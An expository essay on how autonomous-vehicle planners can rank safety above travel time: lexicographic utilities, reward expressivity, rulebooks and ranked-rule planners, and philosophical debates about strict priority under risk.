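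To rule out every loss of this kind, the planner has to accept all trades above some cutoff and refuse all those below it, so it drives as if it had a single rate. Denying completeness still gives developers a range of reasonable cutoffs to choose from, but it is a poor reason to build a planner without a single rate.

### Why strict priority has no real-valued utility

People who give safety strict priority over time can rank any two trips, so their preferences are complete. But in 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that no function can assign each option a real number and preserve this kind of ranking. Two travel times, such as 540 and 600 seconds, are enough to prove this if the risk can take any value between 0 and 1 in a million.

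1. At any given risk p, the faster trip is better, so u(p, 540) is greater than u(p, 600). Between these two numbers lies an interval of positive length.
2. Now take any higher risk r. Because safety comes first, even the slow trip at risk p is better than the fast trip at risk r. So u(p, 600) is greater than u(r, 540), and the whole interval for r lies below the interval for p.
3. Each level of risk therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains at least one fraction, because there are fractions between any two different numbers. Pick one fraction from each interval. Different levels of risk then have different fractions.
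4. The fractions are countable, but Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between any two points are not. There are too many levels of risk for each to have its own fraction, so the utility u cannot exist.

A weighted sum avoids the contradiction because its intervals overlap. For any finite weight on risk, a fast trip scores better than the slow trip if the added risk is small enough, so step 2 fails.

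The proof also fails if the options are countable, because there are then enough fractions for all the intervals. In that case, we can construct a utility by listing the options in any order and giving the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The utility of an option is the total weight of all the options worse than it. If A is better than B, A's total includes the weight of B and of everything worse than B, so A has the higher utility.

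Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli (2024), in *Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that Debreu's result makes no practical difference to planners, because computers store numbers with limited precision. They give countability as the condition for a utility to exist, which is stricter than necessary. Travel time on its own can take uncountably many values, yet minus the number of seconds is a valid utility for it. A utility requires only that some countable set of options separates the rest, so that whenever A is better than B, an option from the set ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. Under strict priority, each level of risk would need its own option in that set.

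Limited precision makes it possible to score a list of fixed options, but it doesn't guarantee a utility whose averages rank gambles correctly. With only three outcomes (a safe trip of 540 seconds, a safe trip of 600 seconds and a fatal collision), strict priority for safety still breaks continuity. Whatever finite utility the collision is given, the average favours the faster trip if its collision risk is small enough. If the software can't represent probabilities that small, a large enough weight on collisions can imitate strict priority.

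### Utilities with more than one entry

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that even without continuity, preferences that satisfy the other three conditions have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of a single one. Each entry is averaged separately for each gamble, and the preferred gamble is the one with the higher average in the first entry where the two differ. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, likewise represented rankings by lists of numbers, ordered the way a dictionary orders words, without assuming anything special about the alternatives.

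In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) add a condition called "Safety First" to Hausner's conditions. Under it, any chance of a particular unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, the utility needs only two entries. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). A gamble's average first entry is then minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. In the running example, with u as minus the number of seconds, the slow trip scores about (−0.00000002, −600) and the fast trip about (−0.00000003, −540). The slow trip ranks higher because its first entry is larger, so the second entries are not compared.

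This utility also fixes a problem that Knox and colleagues found in their audit, where a car that crashed halfway usually kept the reward for the distance it had already covered. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a step-by-step formula that scales each step's reward in proportion to the probability that the rest of the drive is safe, so a car that is certain to crash keeps no reward from the steps before the crash.

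But the two-entry version treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad. If "unsafe" means any collision, tapping a bumper is as bad as killing a pedestrian. If it means a fatal collision, one death is as bad as three, and injuries share the second entry with travel time, so they are again traded off against it. Further entries could separate these cases, but each would add another strict priority to justify. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such objectives suit only settings where trade-offs are impossible, and that such settings may be less common in practice.

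Even strict priority for safety over travel time can be represented by a single utility if its values need not be real numbers. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes utilities that take values in number systems with infinitely large and infinitely small members. If a death is infinitely many times as bad as a one-second delay in such a system, even a 1-in-a-trillion chance of death is worse than any finite delay.

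### What a reward function can express

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one real number can represent a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues sought to establish exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the software observes and does. One of their examples is an airport taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

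If the taxi's goal meets the four conditions, it has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. But that reward may depend on the whole drive so far, while most learning algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward exactly when it also meets a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same event to the start of two possible futures must multiply the difference in value between them by a discount factor, from 0 to 1, that can vary with the event but depends on nothing else.

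The preferences of a passenger with a train to catch can violate the fifth condition. Suppose the passenger has a minute to spare and cares only about catching the train. One 40-second delay makes no difference, but a second would make the passenger miss the train. A reward based only on the latest delay would be the same for both. Making the reward depend on the time left before departure solves the problem, and Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar fix for a goal that penalises variable results.

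No such fix works for a goal that breaks one of the first four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values. A developer who accepts a range of exchange rates between collision risk and travel time can still write a reward that uses one of them, but that reward won't represent the full range.

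A limit on average risk breaks independence as well as continuity, as Bowling and colleagues point out for constrained goals in general. Suppose the goal is to minimise average travel time while keeping the average risk at or below 2.5 in 100 million. The slow trip is then better than the fast one, which exceeds the limit. Now toss a coin between each of them and a very cautious trip that takes 700 seconds at a risk of 1 in 100 million:

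| Option | Average risk per 100 million trips | Average time | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trip | 2 | 600 seconds | yes |
| Fast trip | 3 | 540 seconds | no |
| Coin toss: slow or cautious | 1.5 | 650 seconds | yes |
| Coin toss: fast or cautious | 2 | 620 seconds | yes |

Both coin tosses stay within the limit, and the one that includes the fast trip takes less time on average. Mixing each trip with the same third option has reversed the preference between them, which violates the independence axiom.

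Software with such a limit may therefore do best by choosing at random. If only the slow and fast trips are available, choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average risk of exactly 2.5 in 100 million and an average time of 570 seconds, which is better than always driving slowly. Strict priority keeps independence and never needs random choice. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about discounting and a finite number of situations, some fixed rule without randomness is optimal from every starting point, as with an ordinary reward.

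In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a stronger result about combining several rewards. They show that, in a given environment with a fixed discount factor, one Markov reward can replace several only if the combined objective ranks policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same way as a weighted sum of the original rewards. Apart from some degenerate cases, a single reward therefore can't express strict priority, a limit on one reward, or an objective that judges each policy by its worst-scoring reward. The last resembles the weighted maximum that Wilde and colleagues proposed for planners.

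The result depends on what it means to express an objective. Skalse and Abate require the single reward to rank all policies in the same order as the original objective, including policies that choose actions at random. If the reward only had to make the right policy the best one, some Markov reward would work for any fixed, non-random policy. They prefer the stricter test because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Their test is reasonable for driving software, which always falls short of the ideal. But it is less decisive for a developer choosing among a few finished versions, because for any finite list with known risks and times, a large enough weight on risk gives the same ranking as strict priority for safety.

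Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what the software could do, rather than what it does, such as that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. Many planners guarantee that a car can always stop safely, which is the same kind of instruction. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as the instruction does, but in general no single reward does so in every environment. For example, a reward that penalised the car for entering any situation from which it couldn't stop in time on a dry road would miss some situations from which it couldn't stop in time on ice.

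## Planners that rank rules instead of weighing them

A planner can choose between trajectories without giving each one a utility, as long as it can tell which of any two is better. A rulebook provides this comparison through a set of driving rules with an order of priority, where each trajectory is scored by how badly it violates each rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer owned by Aptiv, introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) and used them in the company's cars. In a fully ordered rulebook, every rule has strict priority over the rules below it.

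### Rules as violation scores

A rule's score is zero for a trajectory that complies and rises as the violation gets worse. Censi and colleagues focus on what a car should do when it has to break a rule. If a rule for a 45 km/h limit gave every speeding trajectory a score of 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would not lower its score by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking lowers the score even when the car can't avoid a collision.

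The ranking prevents trades between rules of different priority, but the designer's scoring formula still sets an exchange rate within each rule. Under the multiplied version, 10 seconds of speeding with a peak of 50 km/h counts the same as 5 seconds with a peak of 55 km/h.

Rulebooks have no "infeasible" outcomes. They compare disasters too, so the car always has a least bad option and needs no separate fallback.

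### Four ways past an obstacle

Under a rulebook, one trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories:

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
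|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest priority and path length has the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance rank between them, and neither has priority over the other.

Trajectory b is better than a because it gets past the obstacle and does worse only on length. Trajectory d is also better than a, even though it leaves the lane, because the rule against being blocked outranks the rule against leaving the lane. Trajectory c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise scores the same. But b and c remain unranked because b does better on lane keeping, c does better on clearance, and neither rule outranks the other. The same goes for b and d.

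Engineers can settle the order by ranking one rule above the other. From best to worst, it is b, c, d, a if lane keeping outranks clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance outranks lane keeping. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with a stationary vehicle in the car's path. The car squeezed past inside its lane when lane keeping came first, and crossed the line to leave more room when clearance did.

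The order deliberately leaves some pairs of rules unranked, so a regulator could fix the most important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. An unranked pair here means that nobody has yet decided which rule takes priority, whereas philosophers such as Raz hold that some options remain incomparable even after full deliberation. Developers refine the rulebook until it ranks all the rules, because a car can't drive with an incomplete ranking.

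They have two other ways to refine it. They can add a new rule at the bottom, or merge rules of equal rank into one. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already contains. Merging brings weights back, however, because the merged score can be a weighted sum. In one experiment, they merged a penalty for changing lanes close to a junction with a penalty for turning away from the lane's direction, and the path depended on the constant they put in front of the turning penalty. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighted planning as the case in which all rules have equal rank. (Strictly, equal rank alone leaves a trade-off between two rules undecided, and the weights come in when engineers merge them.)

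nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups, down to rules such as "do not scare farm animals". Their illustration for a robotaxi has human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. Progress still affects the choice whenever trajectories tie on everything above it. Ties are common if the higher rules have thresholds, since a car that must stay 1 metre from a parked van scores zero at 1.5 metres and at 2. If the top rule scored the collision probability itself, almost nothing would tie and time would hardly ever count, which is the main objection to strict priority.

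### Ranking one harm above another

Strict priority can also make a crash worse. In another of nuTonomy's experiments, the planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and needed nearly 13 metres to stop with its braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared. When a single rule scored the speed of any impact, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because that gave the car more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault had priority over avoiding others, it stayed in its lane and planned to hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed.

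Under the ranking, no reduction in impact speed could have justified the swerve. A weighted score could have favored swerving, despite putting the car at fault, if the crash would be much gentler but not if it would be only slightly gentler. Censi and colleagues say that national rules, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after a public debate.

The 2019 rulebook compares definite outcomes, such as a crash at a certain speed, but a planner can only predict outcomes. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the comparison to uncertain outcomes. It still allows rules to be left unranked relative to each other, such as the safety of property and the safety of animals.

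### Solving one objective at a time

A rulebook defines the best trajectory but doesn't find it. If the rules are fully ordered, the usual method is sequential, and *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) sets it out for robots that move around and handle objects:

1. Find the lowest possible violation of the top rule.
2. Add a constraint that keeps the top rule at that level, then minimise the violation of the next rule.
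3. Repeat down the list, keeping every earlier result as a constraint.

Suppose the running example had a third trip that takes 590 seconds and has the same risk as the slow one (2 in 100 million). If risk ranks first, the planner discards the 540-second trip in step 1 because its risk is higher. In step 2, it picks the 590-second trip over the 600-second one.

Researchers used this idea before rulebooks existed, calling it minimum-violation planning. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no trajectory can satisfy all of it. The method in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) considers only trajectories that reach the destination, finds the least unsafe of them, and then minimises cost among those. Arrival therefore ranks above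 safety and safety above cost, so staying parked is never an option, however safe it would be.

Halder, Christ and Althoff (2023), in *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, built a sequential planner for road traffic. It first restricts the search to states the car can reach without a collision, and if there are none, an emergency manoeuvre takes over. Within this hard constraint, the planner ranks five rules: keep a safe distance, don't brake without a reason, obey the speed limit, don't hold up traffic, and reach the goal within a set period. Comfort ranks below all five. The planner controls only the car's speed along a fixed path. Its optimisation problem is "mixed-integer", meaning that it combines continuous quantities such as speed with yes-or-no variables, which allows the solver to find the true optimum.

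A car can satisfy a rule by more than the rule requires, and later planning steps may use up that margin. In one scenario, some violation of the safe-distance rule was unavoidable, and it stayed at 0.04 through every step. The margin on the rule against holding up traffic shrank from 0.87 to 0.38 in the step for reaching the goal. The final step reduced the comfort cost from 19.25 to 6.03 without changing any rule's score.

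Halder and colleagues compared this planner with three others in 1,780 simulated scenarios:

| Planner | Scenarios solved | Scenarios with a larger violation than necessary | Average solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules as hard constraints | 99 | 0 | 0.02 s |
| One weight for all five rules | 1,780 | 1,526 | 0.04 s |
| One weight for each rule | 1,780 | 832 | 0.05 s |
| Ranked rules | 1,780 | 0 | 0.33 s |

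In most of these scenarios, no trajectory satisfied all the rules (first row), which is a strong argument for planning how to break them. The comparison with weights is less conclusive. Halder and colleagues tuned the weights on a single scenario, to match the ranking planner there as closely as possible. Their results show that weights that suit one situation transfer badly to others, but not whether better weights could have followed the ranking. The ranking planner scores zero by definition, because its own violations are the standard for what is necessary. The count also does not distinguish small excesses from large ones, and it leaves out any rule that the ranking planner obeyed and a weighted planner broke.

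The ranking planner takes 0.33 seconds, more than three times the limit for a planner that replans every tenth of a second. Halder and colleagues say it can stop early and return the result of the last completed step, which already satisfies the most important rules as far as possible. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) continues this approach, and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller intended to be fast enough to use on the road.

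The planner in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) ranks safety margins first, then permission to use a lane, then comfort. A separate hard constraint enforces the minimum gap to other vehicles. The lowest level combines energy use, unnecessary lane changes and lack of progress. The planner can't reduce a safety margin to save time, but it still weighs time against fuel.

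### Slack: a bounded loss on a higher objective

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, found a strict order too rigid and added slack. Slack is a fixed amount by which the planner may fall short of the best value on a higher-ranked objective to do better on a lower-ranked one. In the running example, with risk ranked first and a slack of 1 in 100 million, the planner may take any trip with a risk of up to 3 in 100 million, so it takes the fast one.

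Like any fixed limit on risk, the slack does not depend on how much time the added risk saves, so the planner would use all of it to save a single second. The engineer who chooses the slack sets how much safety the planner can give up, but the time saved in return depends on the road.

Slack can also make a choice depend on options that the planner doesn't take. Add a middle trip to the running example:

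| Trip | Risk per 100 million trips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | 600 seconds |
| Middle | 2.5 | 570 seconds |
| Fast | 3 | 540 seconds |

With a slack of 0.6, the planner accepts any risk up to 0.6 above that of the safest trip. The limit is therefore 2.6, and it chooses the middle trip. If roadworks make the slow trip unavailable, the safest remaining trip has a risk of 2.5, so the limit rises to 3.1 and the planner chooses the fast trip. It accepts more risk because it lost an option it would not have taken. No utility that gives each trip a fixed number produces both choices, because it would have to rank the middle trip above the fast one in one case and below it in the other. Slack therefore does avoid a single utility, but few passengers would want a car that chose this way.

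Small losses can accumulate over a drive, so Wray and colleagues limit the loss from each decision to (1 − γ) times the total slack, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and a slack of 10 seconds, each decision may lose up to a tenth of a second, and the discounted losses can't add up to more than 10 seconds.

Their test involved travel time and driver fatigue instead of collision risk. The planner chose routes on maps of parts of ten American cities for a car that could drive itself only on roads with speed limits of at least 30 mph. When the driver was attentive, the planner put travel time first, but could add up to 10 seconds to favour roads where the car drove itself. When the driver was tired, it put reducing fatigue first. As intended, it chose direct routes for attentive drivers and longer, more automated ones for tired drivers. On the largest map, the ranked planner took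 four and a half hours on an ordinary processor, compared with four hours for a weighted sum. A graphics processor cut the ranked planner's time to under nine minutes.

The order of priority in this method depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for planners with ranked rules, also lets the order vary. An ambulance on duty, unlike an ordinary car, may put progress above rules about the road, for example by driving against traffic.

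Wray and colleagues also prove that no fixed weights can reproduce some of their planner's policies. Their proof uses an example in which the order of the objectives reverses between states. Two states require a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first objective, and two others require 2/3. The argument doesn't apply to a ranking that stays the same in every state, such as one that always puts safety first.

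### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first tries to satisfy every rule. If that is impossible, it relaxes only the lowest-priority group of rules, then only the next group, then both, and so on upwards. Three groups give eight combinations, and each further group doubles the number. The car's physical limits on braking and steering apply throughout.

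Xiao and colleagues tried this on three simulated scenes with eight rules, from keeping clear of pedestrians at the top to driving above a minimum speed at the bottom. In one scene, the car couldn't keep its distance from a parked car, a moving car and a pedestrian without falling below the minimum speed. The planner's violation score for the speed rule was 0.539, compared with 0.682 for a trajectory based on one the researchers had drawn by hand. They propose using this comparison as a test that a trajectory fails if the software can find a better one. They acknowledge that the test would fail a trajectory that was only very slightly worse than the best, and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

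In another scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked vehicle. The planner stopped behind the vehicle and broke only the minimum-speed rule, which is the best result under the ranking. Xiao and colleagues write that this "might not be a desirable behavior", and they relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort as well. The car then left its lane slightly and drove past, with a violation of 0.058 for lane keeping and 0.359 for minimum speed. Lane keeping outranks minimum speed, so this trajectory is worse by their own ranking. They accepted a small violation of a higher rule to make progress, as most drivers would, but a strict ranking forbids that trade. Either the ranking was wrong for this street or the planner needed to weigh the two rules against each other.

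The method still contains such rates. Once the planner has used the ranking to relax several groups of rules, it minimises a weighted sum of their squared violations, with larger weights for higher groups. These weights determine how far each relaxed rule gives way.

### One large weight can act as a strict priority

One large weight can imitate strict priority when risk comes in steps, a case that Debreu's impossibility proof doesn't cover. Suppose the software resolves a trip's collision probability to 1 in a billion and no trip lasts longer than 3,600 seconds. Give each second a weight of 1 and each collision a weight of a. Two trips with different risks then differ by at least 1 in a billion, which contributes at least a × 0.000000001 to the score. The time saved can't exceed 3,600 seconds, so it never makes up for the risk if

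a > 3,600 / 0.000000001 = 3.6 trillion seconds per collision

This weight treats one collision as equal to a billion hours of travel time, or about 114,000 years. In the running example, the added risk would take at least 36,000 points off the fast trip's score, while the time it saves would add 60. Time would still decide between trips of equal risk. If an hour is worth $20, the weight comes to $20 billion per collision, about 1,400 times the official US value of a statistical life.

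The planner's choices now depend heavily on the resolution of its probabilities. If the software kept finer probabilities, the same weight would be an ordinary exchange rate, and the planner would accept an added risk of 1 in a trillion to save 4 seconds. If the software rounds down to the nearest billionth, it treats some added risks just below 1 in a billion as zero. Over the 6,000 or so choices in a ten-minute trip, the ignored risk could add up to almost 6 in a million, or 300 times the total risk of the slow trip. A resolution fine enough for comparing whole trips can therefore be much too coarse for comparing trajectories.

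### Growing powers for longer rankings

With more than two rules, every weight has to outweigh everything below it. Penlington, Zanardi and Frazzoli do this with powers of a single multiplier λ. For five rules, with violations r₀ for the most important to r₄ for the least, their score is

λ⁵r₀ + λ⁴r₁ + λ³r₂ + λ²r₃ + λr₄

To see why this works, compare two trajectories and find the most important rule on which they differ. All the terms above it are equal and cancel. If the rule is r₁, the difference in its term grows as λ⁴, while the terms below it grow no faster than λ³. When λ is large enough, the r₁ term decides the comparison. (Penlington and colleagues state their proof in terms of the ratio of the two scores. That ratio tends to 1 if both trajectories violate a higher rule equally, so the argument is safer with differences.)

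The less two trajectories differ on r₁, the larger λ must be for that difference to decide which one ranks higher. Nobody knows the necessary value in advance, so the software raises λ as it searches. One version finds a complete solution for each λ before raising it again. A faster version raises λ after every small improvement, but it may stop at a trajectory that isn't the best of those that violate no rule more important than necessary.

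Penlington and colleagues tested both versions in simulation, ranking collision avoidance first and progress last. In one test, a pedestrian stepped into the road and froze. At 50 km/h the car couldn't stop in time, so it steered into the opposite lane, passed the pedestrian and returned. At 18 km/h it stopped in its lane. In another test, the car had finished overtaking and was still in the lane for oncoming traffic. An earlier scoring method kept it there, because driving straight on broke fewer rules than moving back. Both new versions returned it to its own lane, because the rule against driving on the wrong side outranks the rule against being off-centre. These two short case studies show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

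The shape of each penalty matters as well as its weight. Suppose a car could break a higher rule by an amount v and gain v on a lower one. If the car minimizes the score λv − v, any λ above 1 makes v = 0 the best choice. With a squared penalty, the score is λv² − v, which is lowest at v = 1/(2λ). However large λ is, the car breaks the higher rule a little, because a small enough violation adds less to the score than the gain on the lower rule subtracts. Penlington and colleagues assume penalties that are similarly flat near zero, and note that a finite λ can leave the solution slightly outside the set they want. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) is part of a line of work on finding weights that are guaranteed to be sufficient.

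### When the numbers become too large

Stacking many levels can exceed the precision of the computer's arithmetic. If every rule has a score from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001, setting λ to 1,001 is just enough to reproduce the ranking exactly, because one step on any rule then outweighs the worst possible scores on all the rules below it. With six rules, the top weight is about 10¹⁵ times the bottom one. Ordinary 64-bit numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and near 10¹⁵ neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart. If the car has to violate the top rule badly, a change of 0.001 on the bottom rule is lost to rounding. The dozen groups that Censi and colleagues had in mind would need a top weight of about 10³³.

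The loss is greatest when the car breaks an important rule, which is the situation rulebooks are meant to handle. While the car satisfies the top rules, their terms are zero and the lower rules still affect the score. Large weights also make the search harder. Many solvers improve a trajectory by following the slope of its score, and if one rule's slope is trillions of times steeper than another's, a step small enough for the first rule hardly changes the second rule's term. Penlington and colleagues warn that their method may become numerically unstable or intractable in some scenarios, and they leave a remedy to future work.

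Solving for one rule at a time keeps the numbers small but takes a separate optimisation for each rule. It doesn't enforce the ranking perfectly either, because numerical solvers satisfy constraints only to within a small tolerance. Each later step can therefore cause a slight, unintended worsening of a higher-ranked rule.

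## Strict priority for safety when every trip carries some risk

No trip has zero collision risk, so a planner that ranks this risk first will choose a longer trip whenever that reduces it, however slightly, even with unlimited numerical precision. In the running example, it would replace the slow trip with a 1,200-second one that lowered the risk from 2 in 100 million to 1.9 in 100 million, and it would usually rank staying parked above both. If a developer requires it to drive, it will drive very slowly wherever that is safest, because travel time affects its choice only when options have equal risk, which is rare.

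Philosophers have debated the same difficulty for moral views that give one consideration strict priority over another. As Norcross pointed out about speed limits, most people accept small risks of death for convenience, so a defender of strict priority has to explain which risks are acceptable.

### Three answers and their costs

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three rules for acts that might violate an absolute prohibition and objects to all of them.

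Under the strictest rule, an act is wrong if it has any chance of violating an absolute prohibition. For example, if people have an absolute duty to keep promises, every act is wrong, because anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten. A planner with this rule would have no permissible trajectory, because every trajectory carries some risk of collision.

The most lenient rule applies the prohibition only to acts that are certain to violate it. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would hardly ever apply. A planner could take a trajectory with a 99.9% chance of hitting a pedestrian if it saved enough time.

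The third rule sets a risk threshold. Below the threshold, a large enough benefit can justify the risk, and above it nothing can. Suppose the threshold is a 1-in-a-million chance of a collision. A car could overtake a cyclist at a risk of 0.7 in a million, then turn left through a tight gap at a further 0.7 in a million. Each manoeuvre saves enough time to justify its risk, whether or not the car does the other. But the two together carry a risk of 1.4 in a million, so the threshold forbids the combination. Huemer finds this paradoxical, because two acts that are each fine regardless of the other should also be fine together. (The condition excludes cases such as a bomb that someone can defuse by cutting either of two wires, but that explodes if they cut both.)

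One reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk, so that the overtake uses up most of the allowance and the car has to wait at the turn. Huemer argues that such a rule would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold risk of punishing an innocent person, the total risk over millions of trials would far exceed that threshold.

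It is also unclear whose acts count toward the total. If every jury's convictions count, the standard of proof must rise toward certainty with each new trial. If only a jury's own convictions count, one jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

A defender of absolute prohibitions might apply them only to intended harm. Huemer objects that the problem returns when someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. A more basic problem for a planner is that ordinary collisions are unintended side effects of driving. A ban on intended harm would therefore allow the car to pass parked cars at any speed, and some other principle would have to limit the risk.

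### Ranked values and a speed limit

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that strict priority can give satisfactory guidance about risk if its defenders use the right decision theory. In the main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for autonomous vehicles. Passengers would enjoy the faster rides, but public safety has strict priority, and a higher limit would do great harm if the public is careless.

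One way to model strict priority is to give a death an infinite penalty, but then every option with some chance of a death gets the same score, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Both limits carry some chance of a death, so both score minus infinity, and the official may choose either. Likewise, a doctor could choose either of two drugs, even if one had a 20% chance of killing the patient and the other had a 1% chance. A planner using this penalty could not rank a careful trajectory above a reckless one if both carried some risk of death.

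The remedy is a two-entry utility of the kind that Hausner introduced, with finite numbers for safety in the first entry and for passenger satisfaction in the second. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, a doctoral thesis that restates the argument, assigns these values:

| Option | Public careless | Public careful |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | (−1,000, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Keep the limit | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

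If the chance of carelessness is 5% either way, raising the limit gives an average of (−50, 1) and keeping it gives (−0.1, −1). Keeping the limit has the higher first entry, so the official now has a definite answer even though both options are risky.

With ranked values alone, every risk still counts, however small. In a second version of the example, the higher limit makes the public more alert. The chance of carelessness is 0.1% if the official raises the limit and 45% if the official keeps it. Raising the limit averages (−1, 1) and keeping it averages (−0.9, −1), so the official must still keep the current limit. Lee-Stronach accepts that some risks are small enough to ignore and adds a threshold based on odds. The official ignores any possibility that is too unlikely compared with the most probable alternative.

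With the threshold at odds of 1 to 99, the official ignores the 0.1% chance of carelessness, whose odds are 1 to 999, and treats the public as certain to be careful under the higher limit. The official still counts the 45% chance. Raising the limit now scores (0, 1) and not raising it scores (−0.9, −1), so the official raises it.

A weakness of this result is that a fixed threshold ignores how harmful a possibility would be. Before the official applied the threshold, raising the limit had the greater expected harm, all of it from the possibility that the official then dropped. If carelessness under the higher limit were a thousand times as harmful, the expected harm would be 1,000 instead of 1, and the same threshold would still remove it. Lee-Stronach lets the threshold vary with the stakes, so an official could lower it for a worse disaster. But the threshold then depends on both probability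 and severity, which expected harm already combines.

The threshold also needs a justification. Lee-Stronach proposes using whichever threshold gives the best expected results when followed as a rule, with safety ranked first and passenger satisfaction breaking ties. People with limited time and poor information may protect the public better if they ignore far-fetched possibilities. This reasoning suits a human official better than a planner. A planner with a tenth of a second to choose a trajectory has good reason not to simulate every improbable event. But once a developer knows that the fast setting adds 1 in 100 million to the risk of a death, ignoring that figure saves no computing time and makes nobody safer. Lee-Stronach concedes that more capable agents might handle very small probabilities, in which case the original problem would return.

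### Grouping risks within a decision

Lee-Stronach also answers the objection from combined acts. Suppose the official should raise the limit only if the chance that the public will be careful all week is high enough to count. The chance of care on weekdays may pass that threshold, and so may the chance of care at weekends, while the chance of both does not, so the official seems to get two answers. Lee-Stronach's solution is to list every possibility without overlap (careful all week, on weekdays only, at weekends only, or never) and apply the threshold to that list.

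Even with a complete list of possibilities, the result can depend on how they are grouped. Say there is a 0.8% chance that the public will be careless only on weekdays, a 0.8% chance that it will be careless only at weekends, and a 98.4% chance that it will always be careful. Taken separately, each kind of carelessness has odds of 1 to 123 relative to the public always being careful, so a threshold of 1 to 99 removes both. If the official groups them as "careless at some time", the odds are about 1 to 62 and the risk stays.

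According to Lee-Stronach, a moral theory has to specify which grouping matters. If children are in more danger at weekends, fairness may require treating that risk separately. For a nuclear accident that would endanger everyone equally, the chance that it happens at all may be what matters. Once the theory specifies the grouping, the threshold gives consistent results, which answers the charge of contradiction. But strict priority does not itself determine the grouping, and in this example the speed limit depends on the grouping.

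### A ceiling on the value of saved time

In the thesis, Lee-Stronach also offers a way to keep a single utility, in which lesser benefits add up towards a ceiling they never reach. For example, if saving a life is worth 10, curing ten thousand headaches might be worth 5, and curing more would bring the total closer to 10. No number of cured headaches is then worth as much as a life. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, so a donor should prefer to cure the ten thousand headaches. This gives saving a life strict priority when outcomes are certain, while still allowing trade-offs between risks without a threshold.

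Someone can hold that no amount of saved time outweighs a certain death and still use one real-valued utility that accepts small risks to save time. Such a utility conflicts only with strict priority for safety, which rules out any increase in risk, however small, to save time.

It is hard to decide which acts to count together. Suppose the donor receives the same amount again. If the earlier cures count, curing another ten thousand headaches adds only 0.001, so the donor should now try to save the life. If they don't count, the new cures are worth 5 and the donor should cure headaches again.

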